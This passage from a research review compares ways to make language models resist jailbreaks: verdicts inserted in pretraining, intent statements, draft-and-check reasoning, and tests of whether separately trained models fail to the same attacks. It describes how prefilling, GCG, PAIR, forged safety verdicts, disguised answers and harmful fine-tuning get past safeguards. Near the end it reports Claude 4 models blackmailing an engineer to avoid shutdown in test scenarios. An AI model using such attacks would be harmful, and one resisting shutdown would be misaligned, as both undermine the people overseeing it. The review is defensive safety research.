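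That argument rules out only the possibility that more safety data always help. There could also be a best amount, beyond which more data do harm. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), nine versions of a 120-billion-weight model received between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of data intended to prevent misbehaviour, all at the same stage of training. The benefit went up and down as the amount grew. Sam and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by giving each model the same number of safety tokens. They could also have repeated the pretraining runs, since the spread they report for attack success under ordinary decoding comes from sampling answers five times.

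### How much newer the safety data could be

If safety data work as well when they are added later in training, a developer does not have to fix them at the same time as the rest of the pretraining data. In the hypothetical timeline, the pretraining data date from month 0, and the model is released in month 8 and retired in month 20. Suppose base training runs from month 1 to month 6. Safety data added at the 20% mark could then date from month 2, and safety data added at the 60% mark from month 4. They would be six or four months old at release instead of eight, and 18 or 16 months old at retirement instead of 20.

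Starting at 60% therefore halves the age of the safety data when the model is released, but reduces it by only a fifth when the model is retired. The developer could do a little better by adding new documents until the run ends, since only the first batch has to be ready at the start.

The figures also hold only if a late start is harmless, which is least certain for open-weight models. The main benefit Maini and colleagues found was resistance to fine-tuning, which matters most for these models. After the mathematics training, the best start under ordinary decoding was around 20%, and one of the paper's captions recommends 0% or 20%. A developer of an open-weight model might reasonably start at 20% and gain only two months. A start at 60% seems easier to justify for a hosted model that nobody outside the company can fine-tune.

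Newer data would help only if they contained something new. Another four months of web text would add very little about fraud or poison. It could add new attack forms, or examples that reflect a change in the developer's rules, but the recipe that Sam and colleagues tested was not designed to supply either. They changed where one prepared set of safety data appeared in pretraining, but not how old the data were. Their results are evidence that some delay in introducing safety data can be harmless or even useful, which a developer would need to know before trying fresher data. The results do not show whether fresh jailbreak examples in the last part of pretraining would protect against the next jailbreaks.

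Some evidence supports inserting the dialogues later than 60% of the way through training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) placed the same 500 million tokens about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems either in the last 9% of base training or in the final 1%. Base models changed their behaviour more with late data than with data spread throughout training, and the paper concludes that late insertion may provide most of the benefit. But it measured how often models chose misaligned actions, not whether a person can trick a model into giving harmful help.

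*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reported less encouraging results. Documents added in mid-training improved a model under favourable conditions, but the effect carried over inconsistently to behaviour that the researchers could not demonstrate directly. Small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override it. These experiments used larger and newer models than SafeLM, though mostly with one training run per condition and in one simple setting. If refusals have the same weakness, safety data added late would be more current, but their effect would be easier to undo. They would also work least well against unseen attacks, for which a developer has no direct demonstrations.

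Another advantage of post-training is that developers can attack the model and train it on the attacks that succeed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes building safety examples for the language model Beam in rounds. Its developers trained a model, generated prompts meant to make it give harmful answers or refuse harmless requests, added the prompts that worked to the data, and trained again. In the final version, safety examples made up 1.6% of the dataset for that stage. This procedure needs a model that can already answer requests, so developers can't use it before pretraining starts. They could instead attack the previous model and hope that the new one has similar weaknesses. Or they could copy the base model late in pretraining, briefly post-train the copy, attack it, and add the successful attacks to the last few per cent of the pretraining run.

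## Training a model to check what it is writing

SafeLM's refusal dialogues give a model no practice in stopping once it has begun to help. A team at Tsinghua University designed Safety Reflection Pretraining, described in *Beyond Safe Data*, to supply that practice. The method adds a short safety verdict after every hundred words or so of pretraining text. The finished model writes the same kind of verdict on its own answers and stops when the verdict is "unsafe". The team also trained a model with verdicts only in post-training. It resisted most attacks, and adding verdicts to pretraining as well eliminated 41% to 79% of the remaining successful attacks, depending on the test.

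### How the verdicts get into the text

A program splits each document into sentences and groups them into segments of at most 100 words. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small open safety classifier, labels each segment. After a safe segment, the program inserts "Safe" between two markers. After an unsafe one, it inserts "Unsafe" and the kind of harm, such as violence, and adds the marker that ends a text. It then rejoins the segments in their original order. The model learns to predict the labels just as it predicts ordinary words.

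SafeLM's harm tag sometimes appears before the harmful passage, and it is much less effective without SafeBeam. By contrast, a reflection always comes right after the passage it classifies, and an unsafe label ends the answer under ordinary decoding.

Post-training has to use the same format. The team also added verdicts to the example answers, starting each one with a verdict on the user's request. When a model pretrained with verdicts got ordinary post-training instead, prefilling attacks succeeded 65.5% of the time, about as often as against a model that had never seen a verdict (64.2%).

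Prefilling also succeeds less often when the segments are shorter. In a smaller model with 360 million weights, it succeeded 21.2% of the time with a verdict every 100 words and 39.4% with one every 300. The interval also limits how much harmful text the model can write before it stops. An operator who shows answers as the model writes them would have to hold back each segment until its verdict arrived.

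### Harmful answers from safe facts

The team argues against relying on filtering or rewriting because a model can put together harmful answers from harmless text. To test this, they built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world in which 10,000 invented drugs are randomly linked to 1,500 invented health outcomes, some of them unsafe. Forward sentences go from a drug to its outcome, and reverse sentences go from an outcome to a drug that causes it. Forward sentences count as harmless even when the outcome is heart failure, because patients ask about side effects. Only a reverse sentence about an unsafe outcome counts as harmful, because a reader could use it to hurt someone.

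For each treatment of the text, the team pretrained a model with 135 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens, then taught it to refuse the harmful questions. The table shows how often attacks still got a correct harmful answer.

| Treatment of the pretraining text | Prefilling | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful sentences rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
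| All text on unsafe outcomes removed | near 0% | near 0% |
| Harmful sentences removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered model's training data had no sentences that answered a harmful question. But the data did include the fact that a certain drug leads to heart failure, and the model had learned from safe outcomes how to work back from an outcome to a drug. It combined the two to get the answer. Rewriting the data worked even less well than filtering it, probably because a warning can still connect the drug with the harm.

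Removing everything about unsafe outcomes from the training data worked, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of that drop is due to the experiment's design, because some of the harmless questions were about dangerous side effects, which this model had never read about. The model with verdicts scored 75.0% on the same questions.

MedSafetyWorld shows that filtering can fail in this way, but gives little evidence of how often it does. Its harmful answer is the name of one or two drugs, which the model can find by reversing a fact it knows. Instructions for making a weapon are much longer, and a model may be less able to rebuild them from scattered safe facts.

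### Learning the verdicts early or late

For the main test, the team pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages already filtered for quality and safety. They then post-trained the models on a public instruction dataset that includes WildJailbreak. The standard model, SafeLM and the model with verdicts all refused nearly every direct harmful request, but they differed widely under attack. The figures below show the share of attacks that drew a compliant answer, as judged by another language model.

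| Attack | Standard model | SafeLM | Verdicts in post-training only | Verdicts in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 64.2% | 60.9% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG, DirectHarm4 requests | 21.2% | 24.9% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 35.7% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 1.6% |

Most of the gain came from post-training. It accounts for 46.6 of the 56.8 points between the standard model and the best one on prefilling attacks, and its share is just as large on the GCG tests. The comparison with SafeLM is less controlled, because SafeLM had about six times as much pretraining text and different post-training.

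The GCG suffixes were again new to each model, but prefilling was less so because the post-training data included "safety recovery" examples. In these, an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal.

Including verdicts in pretraining also made the model better at recognising harm. On unsafe answers from four public benchmarks, the model with verdicts in both stages caught 91.2%, against 80.4% for the one with verdicts only in post-training. It also raised more false alarms. Precision, the share of unsafe verdicts that were correct, was 94.9% instead of 97.8%, so for every 1,000 unsafe answers tested, the model wrongly flagged about 49 harmless ones instead of 18. It was not noticeably less helpful on 300 ordinary requests, where it was helpful 96.0% of the time, against 93.7% for the standard model and 88.7% for SafeLM.

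These miss rates give a rough estimate of how often attacks should succeed. Suppose that without verdicts, prefilling would draw a harmful answer 64.2% of the time, as it did from the standard model, and that verdicts miss the same share of these answers as they do on the benchmarks. Attacks would then succeed 12.6% of the time with verdicts only in post-training and 5.6% with verdicts in both stages. The measured rates were higher, at 17.7% and 7.5%, probably because some attacks stop the model from writing a verdict or lead to text that is harder to judge than the benchmarks. In the team's breakdown, adding verdicts to pretraining made both wrong and missing verdicts rarer.

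Qwen3Guard, the classifier that supplied the labels, caught 91.3% of the unsafe answers on the same benchmarks. The pretrained model nearly matches it and probably misses some of the same kinds of unsafe answers, so more pretraining on the same labels might not help much.

The comparison may also overstate the benefit of pretraining. The team used only half of the available post-training data, so that heavy post-training would not obscure the effect they were studying. The model with verdicts in both stages also saw far more verdicts, over a much wider range of text, and the team think this wider range is probably why it judged text better. If they are right, a developer might get much of the benefit by labelling a broad sample of text for mid-training. For larger models, the team suggest adding verdicts only to a later part of pretraining.

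They repeated the comparison on models with 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion weights. Including verdicts in both pretraining and post-training gave the best resistance at every size. When verdicts appeared only in post-training, judgement improved rapidly with model size, but at 4 billion weights it was still worse than with verdicts in both stages. Current frontier models are far larger, so verdicts in pretraining may add little to their ability to recognise harm, though they could still make the habit of checking harder to remove.

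### When outsiders control the fine-tuning

The clearest advantage of early verdicts appeared when the team tried to remove them by fine-tuning. These tests assume that a company hosts the model and lets customers fine-tune it without access to its weights. The company mixes about 30 of its own post-training examples into the customer's data. It also begins each answer with the marker that opens a verdict, which prompts the model to write one.

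Under these conditions, fine-tuning on school mathematics left the attack success rate at 0.0%, and fine-tuning on harmful answers raised it only to 7.0%. After the same fine-tuning on harmful answers, attacks succeeded more than 75% of the time against the standard model and SafeLM, and more than 60% of the time against SafeLM with SafeBeam. A model that learned to give verdicts only in post-training also kept that ability after fine-tuning on mathematics, but soon lost it when fine-tuned on harmful answers.

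Without the company's two precautions, the attack success rates for the model with verdicts in both stages rose to 20.8% after training on mathematics and 79.5% after harmful training. The team also tried adding a short hint about the next passage to each verdict. This cut the success rate of prefilling attacks to 0.3%, but attacks succeeded 33.5% of the time after training on mathematics without the precautions.

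This narrows the case for putting the check in pretraining. A built-in check matters most in an open-weight model, but a user can remove the verdicts by fine-tuning the model on harmful answers. On a hosted service the verdicts last much longer, but the company could also run a classifier beside the model and replace the classifier when new jailbreaks get past it. Verdicts learned in pretraining seem most useful as a second layer of defense on a hosted service that sells fine-tuning, and in open-weight models that people run without changing them.

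### Checks taught in post-training

Developers were already teaching models to check themselves in post-training. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method OpenAI used for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then put the relevant safety rules into the prompts and collected answers whose reasoning referred to them. It removed the rules from the prompts before training on these answers, so the model had to learn both the rules and how to apply them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a scoring model with access to the rules rated the answers.

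In the published example, the o1 model decodes a request written in cipher in its reasoning, works out which rule the request breaks, and refuses. OpenAI reported strong generalisation to situations outside the training data, but its announcement includes no figures for this and no list of the attacks left out of training.

A later study suggests that this kind of training leaves some older behaviour in place. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on safety reasoning written by larger ones. When a trained model gave a harmful answer, it often answered the same prompt safely in most of eight attempts. Its unsafe answers also had internal representations closer to the original model's than its safe answers did. Picking whichever of the eight answers was least similar to the original model's cut attack success by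 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark.

Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the unsafe answers to the "base" model, but their base models were Qwen, Llama and Gemma assistants that had already been post-trained. The study therefore shows that late training can leave earlier behaviour intact, but not that the behaviour came from pretraining. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, which may have preserved more of the earlier behaviour than full training would.

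#### Stating the user's intent first

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained existing assistants to state what the user wants before answering. Their method, Intent-FT, uses 100 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, each paired with the plain harmful request it disguises. For each pair, a larger model writes out how to get from the disguised version to the plain one and adds a safe reply. The training set also has five harmless requests for every jailbreak, with their intents stated in the same way, so that the assistants don't learn to treat every request as suspicious. During use, the operator adds a marker that makes each answer begin with the user's intent.

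None of the attack methods in the tests supplied training data. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting a request after reading the replies, fell from 88% to 19%. The rate for prefilling fell from 41% to 3%, and the rate for DeepInception, which buries the request in nested fiction, fell from 49% to 0%. But WildJailbreak contains role-play and invented scenarios, so DeepInception was a new template for a familiar kind of attack.

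The success rate of an adaptive suffix attack fell from 90% to 7% on the same model, but was still 49% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Part of the drop may come from a weaker attack. The attack normally searches for suffixes that make the answer more likely to open with agreement, which doesn't help when every answer opens with an intent. Yeo and colleagues had it look for refusal phrases instead, a much cruder guide. They also counted an attack as successful only if a judge scored the answer ten out of ten for harm.

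Training defended the models against PAIR better than prompting did. With an earlier method that only asks the model to analyse the intent, PAIR succeeded 32% of the time on Llama and 89% on Qwen. Intent-FT reduced those rates to 19% and 22%.

Attackers with access to the weights could still get many harmful answers by altering the model's internal activations to suppress refusal, but the answers became less reliable. On a test of hazardous biology, the attack lowered the Intent-FT Llama model's accuracy from 70.3% to 60.7%. A milder version of the attack was enough to jailbreak the original model, and it raised that model's accuracy from 70.7% to 74.3%.

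#### Drafting the answer, then checking it

Intent-FT still depends on the model recognising the purpose of a disguised request. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had the model check its own answer instead, reasoning that a purpose is easier to hide in a request than in the answer. Their method, ReSA, trains a model to summarise in a few sentences what it would say, compare the summary with written safety rules, and then answer or refuse. The user sees only the final answer or refusal.

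The full training set has about 80,000 examples, with jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and three attack methods: PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer. A smaller version has 63,000 examples and uses only WildJailbreak. The researchers compared both with a model trained on 262,000 ordinary WildJailbreak answers that had no draft or check. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen 2.5 7B, as judged by a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark.

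| Attack | Original model | Ordinary answers | ReSA, WildJailbreak only | ReSA, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (branching search by an attacker model) | 73.5% | 52.1% | 21.1% | 9.9% |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting inside a new scenario) | 73.8% | 24.3% | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 28.8% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 27.8% | 19.8% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| GPTFuzzer (variations on known templates) | 62.9% | 0.6% | 24.9% | 4.2% |

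TAP succeeded less than half as often against the WildJailbreak model with the check as against the one without it, even though the model with the check had a quarter as many examples. Since both models learned from the same source, this is good evidence that the check itself helps against unseen attacks.

The exception is GPTFuzzer, which succeeded against that model far more often than against the one trained on ordinary answers. This result, from Cao and colleagues' own figures, contradicts their statement that the check did better against every method. The GPTFuzzer examples in the full set lowered the attack's success rate to 4.2%, so training on known attack forms still helped. Like PAIR, TAP uses an attacker model to refine the request, so it was only partly new to the model trained on the full set.

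The full set also had no examples of GCG, prefilling or AutoDAN-Turbo, an attacker that builds a library of strategies. According to Llama Guard, another safety classifier, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 13% of the time against ReSA, 34% against training on ordinary answers and 46% against the original model. Llama Guard counted no successes in GCG's 50 attempts against ReSA, while the HarmBench classifier counted one.

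The check slowed the model on harmless work. Qwen took 77 seconds instead of 58 on a set of mathematics problems, though a variant that skips the check on ordinary questions removed nearly all of the delay. The model did not refuse harmless requests more often.

A further version, trained with reinforcement learning, cut the success rate of the TAP attack on Llama 3.1 8B from 15.0% to 0.3%. Its training also rewarded safe drafts, and nearly all of its drafts were then harmless. The check had few harmful drafts left to detect, so the extra gain probably came from the model no longer drafting harmful answers.

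### What a new attack form leaves unchanged

An attacker can put a request inside any story, but a useful answer still has to contain the harmful help. If the answer is in plain language, the content to check is much the same whether the attack form is old or new. A model that judges its own answer may therefore catch the attack published in month 19 of the hypothetical timeline without being changed, while a detector trained to recognise old forms may miss it. The ReSA comparison supports this for attacks absent from the training data, although all of them came from published methods the researchers already knew.

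The argument fails when the attack also disguises the answer. Cao and colleagues describe an attacker who turned a question about making a home-made bomb deadlier into a survival story about an ordinary container. The draft never mentioned a bomb, so the check passed it, and the researchers think a person might have passed it too. An attacker could also hide the answer in a cipher, or spread the task over a long conversation in which every reply looks harmless. None of the three studies reports testing either method.

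The check can also misjudge explicit harm. For 8.0% of PAIR prompts written against a different model, ReSA wrote a harmful draft and classified it as safe. These errors could explain most of the 10.2% of these attacks that succeeded.

Attackers can also interfere with the check itself. One prefilling test gave ReSA an empty draft to judge, and the success rate of the same PAIR prompts rose from 10.2% to 21.7%. MedSafetyWorld tested a similar attack that started the answer with a forged "safe" verdict. Against a model trained on verdicts only in post-training, it succeeded 44.2% of the time. Against the model trained on verdicts from pretraining onward, it succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the attack supplied only a neutral first word. Pretraining on verdicts therefore helped a great deal, since that model often refused even when its answer began with a false verdict.

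The GCG tests were a weaker challenge. As *Beyond Safe Data* describes the attack, it searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply agreeably, as it did in the SafeBeam tests. An adaptive attacker could instead search for a suffix that makes the model write a safe verdict after harmful text. It is unknown whether early verdicts would remain reliable under such an attack.

A content check also goes out of date when the rules change. Qwen3Guard's labels reflect what counted as unsafe when the team prepared the text. If a developer later added a new category, as Anthropic did for help with building frontier AI models, the old labels would not cover it. Relabelling is cheap, since the team's system needs about 3,200 processor-hours for 100 billion tokens, or $6,400 at $2 an hour. But the developer would have to repeat the pretraining to use the new labels, so a new category probably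 belongs in post-training. Adding it there may not take many examples, as Cao and colleagues found that a model trained on 500 ReSA examples resisted three kinds of jailbreak about as well as one trained on all 80,000.

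## Whether two models trained on the same data fail to the same jailbreaks

If a model's weaknesses came mainly from its pretraining data, a developer could find many of them in advance by attacking an earlier model trained on the same text. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* by comparing models from separate training runs on the same pretraining data. The prompts that jailbroke each model differed noticeably, almost as much as if the data had changed too. But the prompts that worked best against one model usually worked nearly as often against another.

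### How the study compared models

The Allen Institute for AI had already trained base models with 1 billion weights on 25 data recipes, each a collection of web text with its own filtering and mixing. It trained three models on each recipe. The three used the same 100 billion tokens and differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 base models the same post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models. The post-training, a public procedure called Tülu 3, includes about 110,000 safety examples, nearly half of them from WildJailbreak.

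The researchers gave every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 answers per prompt, more than nine million in total. WildGuard, a safety classifier, labeled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its 20 answers that were not refusals.

To compare two models, the researchers correlated their non-refusal rates prompt by prompt. An invented example with four prompts shows what this measures.

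| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Models A and B fail equally often, but not to the same prompts, and their correlation is 0.8. Model C fails much less often than A, but its failure rates rise and fall from prompt to prompt exactly in step with A's, so their correlation is 1. The correlation therefore depends on which prompts work, not on how often a model fails overall.

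With only 20 answers per prompt, chance would keep the correlation between even two identical models below 1. To correct for this, the researchers estimated each model's reliability, ρ, by measuring how well one half of its answers agreed with the other half and scaling the result up to all 20 answers. They then divided the raw correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂). For the recipe they studied most closely, reliabilities were around 0.94, and the correction raised the correlation between separate runs from 0.77 to 0.81.

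WildGuard also misclassifies many refusals as compliance. Its labels give an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, but the researchers estimated 27.8% after checking a sample by hand. These errors matter less for comparing models, because when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models themselves, models from the same run still agreed more than models from separate runs.

### Which prompts work

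Pairs of models built on the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984. The average was 0.811 for separate runs on the same data and 0.779 for runs on different data. Using a separate run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three correlations ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes.

Part of the 0.811 correlation comes from behavior nearly all the models share, such as refusing the plainest requests and complying with the strongest attacks. The researchers could remove that part for 1,212 prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, each of which puts one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 attack templates. For each model, they estimated how well each template worked and how hard each request was to refuse, and subtracted both. The remainder had a correlation of 0.946 within a run, 0.421 between runs on the same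 data and 0.365 between runs on different data. The combinations of template and request that succeed therefore vary much more between runs than the templates that are strong overall.

The best of the 91 templates stayed the best in 67% of model pairs after new post-training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run on the same data. Some of these changes are noise, because each template's score rests on only 5 to 24 prompts. Large differences between templates were more stable. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, a separate pretraining run reversed the order 25.3% of the time. It reversed 8.9% of leads larger than 20 points. For models that shared a pretraining run, the figures were 2.2% and 0.05%.

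Reusing the seed barely raised the correlation between models. The researchers trained one base model twice more with the same starting weights and data order, and after post-training the three versions had a correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models trained on the same recipe with different seeds. Graphics processors do not always carry out arithmetic in the same order, and in test runs the weights already differed after the first training step. Even a developer with a complete record of a training run probably couldn't recreate the model's particular weaknesses.

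Part of the difference between runs lies in how strongly each prompt triggers refusal inside the model. Chang and colleagues measured this with the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. They edited one model so that each prompt activated this direction as strongly as it did in a model from another run. The edit closed about half the gap between the correlation for separate runs and that for a shared run. They tried the edit on only one recipe.

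Ordinary ability tests can easily miss differences in which jailbreaks models fail to. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-weight model had average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5.

### How often a model fails

The pretraining data had more influence on how often a model failed. Across the 150 models, the data recipe explained 49% of the variance in the average non-refusal rate, the pretraining run 32%, and the order of the post-training examples the remaining 19%.

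These shares are uncertain. The 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%, and the shares were 23%, 49% and 28% when Qwen3Guard was the judge. The data clearly affected how often models failed, but the study does not show whether the data mattered more than the run.

Variation between runs also makes it risky to compare two recipes by training one model on each. In this study, such comparisons ranked the recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. Estimating a recipe's average rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three pretraining runs, each with one round of post-training, reduced the error to 1.99 points.

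Small differences in the SafeLM experiments may therefore be due to chance. Attack success was 25.1% without moral-education articles in SafeLM's data and 23.0% with them. If each figure comes from one model and the noise was as large as in Chang and colleagues' study, the standard error of the difference would be nearly five points, so the articles may have had no effect. The 15.8-point gap between standard and safety pretraining would be much harder to explain by chance. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so this estimate is rough.

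### Different safety data

The two rounds of post-training on each base model differed only in the order of the examples. Their correlation of 0.984 therefore shows that the order hardly matters, though post-training itself could still matter.

Chang and colleagues checked this, mainly on one recipe, by replacing all of Tülu 3's safety examples with the same number from other public datasets and leaving the rest of the post-training unchanged. With the new safety data, the gap between sharing a run and sharing only the data was 0.178, almost the same as the 0.175 for the same base models with the original data.

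But changing the safety data had a larger effect on which prompts worked than a new pretraining run did. The correlation between two models built on the same run, one with each safety dataset, was only 0.558. The researchers had predicted it would exceed 0.811, and they now limit their claim about pretraining runs to models with the same post-training.

Nearly all of the drop came from test prompts in WildJailbreak, where the correlation was 0.390. On the HarmBench jailbreaks it was 0.821, higher than the correlation between two separate runs with the original safety data. The original data included WildJailbreak's training prompts and the replacement did not, so safety examples may mostly affect attacks that resemble them. The replacement data also cut the average non-refusal rate, as measured with WildGuard, from 49% to 25%, although the researchers had expected it to rise.

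The 25 pretraining recipes have a similar limitation, because they differ in their web text and none tests the effect of adding refusal dialogues. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) give some evidence in *Similar Models Learn Differently* that safety text could matter more. They made six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion weights and trained each on a different kind of text for another 500 million tokens, about 1% of its training so far. One kind was harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. All the copies then received the same post-training.

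After the first stage of post-training, the copy that had ended on safety text refused harmful requests no more often than the one that had ended on web text. The second stage trained both copies on general preferences between answers. This lowered the refusal rate by 24.0 points in the safety-text copy and 32.2 points in the web-text copy, a difference that a developer would have missed by testing only after the first stage.

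The safety text had to come last, and its benefit nearly disappeared when it made up only a few hundredths of a per cent of the training so far. If the benefit depends on the share of safety text, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens might need about 40 billion tokens of it for the same effect. However, Lu and colleagues measured how often the models refused plain harmful requests. Safety text in pretraining might also change which jailbreaks work, but neither study tested that.

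### Evidence from larger models

Chang and colleagues also compared smaller models trained on the same recipe. The gap between sharing a training run and sharing only the data was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, however, the gap was smallest in the smallest models, so the trend is too unclear to project to models hundreds of times larger.

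Repeating the experiment at such sizes would take a lot of computing. The whole study used about 11,400 processor-hours. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used about 15,000 for each of its ten 7-billion-weight runs, and it tested only the models' abilities.

Studies of existing models give indirect evidence. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models with between 500 million and 70 billion weights. They also measured whether pairs of models represented the same harmless prompts as similar. The more alike two models' representations were, the better a prompt's strength against one model predicted its success against the other. This relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights.

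Angell and colleagues had no repeated runs on the same data, so they could not separate the effect of the data from the effect of the run. Separate runs of a large model might learn more similar representations than separate runs of a small one, and would then share more jailbreaks than runs do at 1 billion weights. Their results make this plausible but do not show that it happens.

A developer can do much less testing and still estimate how often a new model fails to resist jailbreaks. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared models from 24 providers, including large commercial ones. They combined a new model's answers to a few prompts with results from earlier models that behaved similarly. Their method was good at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models with 50 prompts instead of 2,622,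 but the new model's own failure rate on those 50 prompts had 84% of the weight in the estimate.

### Using old attacks on a new model

Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model and tried them on another. They also looked at prompts that worked at least 90% of the time.

| Second model | Non-refusal rate on the best tenth, relative to the first model | Share of nine-in-ten prompts that stayed above nine in ten |
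|---|---|---|
| Same run, new post-training | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| New run, same data | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| New run, different data | 91.9% | 58.7% |

The best old prompts therefore worked only about 7% less often against a new run on the same data. Developers should keep them, because they are easy to rerun and quickly show whether known weaknesses remain. *REPRO* (2026) also reports that attacks found on earlier versions of a commercial model family often worked on later ones, but it did not measure the rate.

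The 7% figure applies to two models with the same size and post-training, which a model and its successor rarely have. Developers also train new models against attacks that worked on the old ones, so old prompts should work less well than the table implies. Differences in size may matter too. The models from the main recipe had an average correlation of 0.67 with OLMo 2 1B, a separately pretrained model of the same size. Smaller versions of these models had correlations of 0.44 and 0.32 with OLMo 2 1B.

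An old list is also a poor way to show that a new model is safe, because it leaves out prompts that failed against the old model but work against the new one. Developers have to attack the finished model to find those prompts. In the hypothetical timeline, base training ends in month 6 and release comes in month 8, so they have less than two months for this after post-training.

Testing could start earlier if it used a briefly post-trained copy of the unfinished base model. This copy should be a better guide than the previous model because it shares most of the new model's pretraining run. But it would need similar safety training, since models from the same run had a correlation of only 0.558 when their safety data differed. Chang and colleagues compared only models from the end of pretraining, so the value of an earlier copy is untested.

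Attack examples from older models may still teach the new model about weaknesses that many training runs share, but developers will have to use post-training or classifiers to deal with weaknesses specific to its own run.

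## Teaching reasons and character instead of attack examples

Even recent examples of attacks cover only what somebody has already tried. A developer can instead train a model on text about how an AI system should behave and why, hoping that it will act on those reasons in situations that no example covered. The reasons for not helping a poisoner, for instance, stay the same when a new jailbreak appears. However, most research on this approach has focused on models that misbehave without an attacker prompting them.

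### Reading about well-behaved AI systems

The main experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether what a model reads about AI systems affects its own behavior. The team pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text. One model trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and lecture transcripts, which made up about 1% of the total. In these documents, an AI system has a tempting chance to deceive people, gain power or avoid being shut down. The AI takes the chance in one model's documents and declines it in the other's.

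The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable action. The table shows how often the base models chose the unacceptable one.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

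The team had generated nearly 3,000 documents describing situations similar to each scenario in the middle column, so a large effect there is unsurprising. The last column is better evidence of generalisation, because the team wrote no documents for its scenarios and the rate still fell from 40% to 6%. But those scenarios came from the same kind of source, a text on AI safety, and had the same two-option format, so the model had learned to handle new cases of a familiar type.

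Post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it. All the models received the same post-training and then a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model chose the unacceptable action 34% of the time and the one with the good documents 9%, which narrowed the gap from 36 points to 25. In several settings, post-training made the model with the good documents slightly worse. The team thinks this is because the safety examples covered misuse, such as toxic content and dangerous knowledge, rather than an AI system's own deception. If so, teaching a model to refuse bad requests does not automatically teach it to behave well, and the reverse may also be true.

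A test on a stronger model was less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens from the same collection of documents, using either the good or the bad behaviour. Both versions then received reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar tasks, but no safety training. They still differed in the expected direction on the original scenarios. In more realistic conversations they behaved about equally well, and both did somewhat better than a model trained without the documents. When the models worked as agents, the documents made no clear difference.

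OpenAI suggests that the documents may simply have made AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model, regardless of how the stories ended. Other kinds of document might still work, but the result shows that a large gain on multiple-choice scenarios can disappear in realistic tasks.

### The right action, with and without reasons

When placed in fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this.

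The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training on scenes like those in the tests. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept those in which it declined to act unethically. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts lowered its average misconduct rate only from 22% to 15% across three tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

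The team then generated new examples by giving the model extra instructions, such as to acknowledge uncertainty and act openly within established rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant in the new examples still declined, but it discussed its ethical reasons more. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

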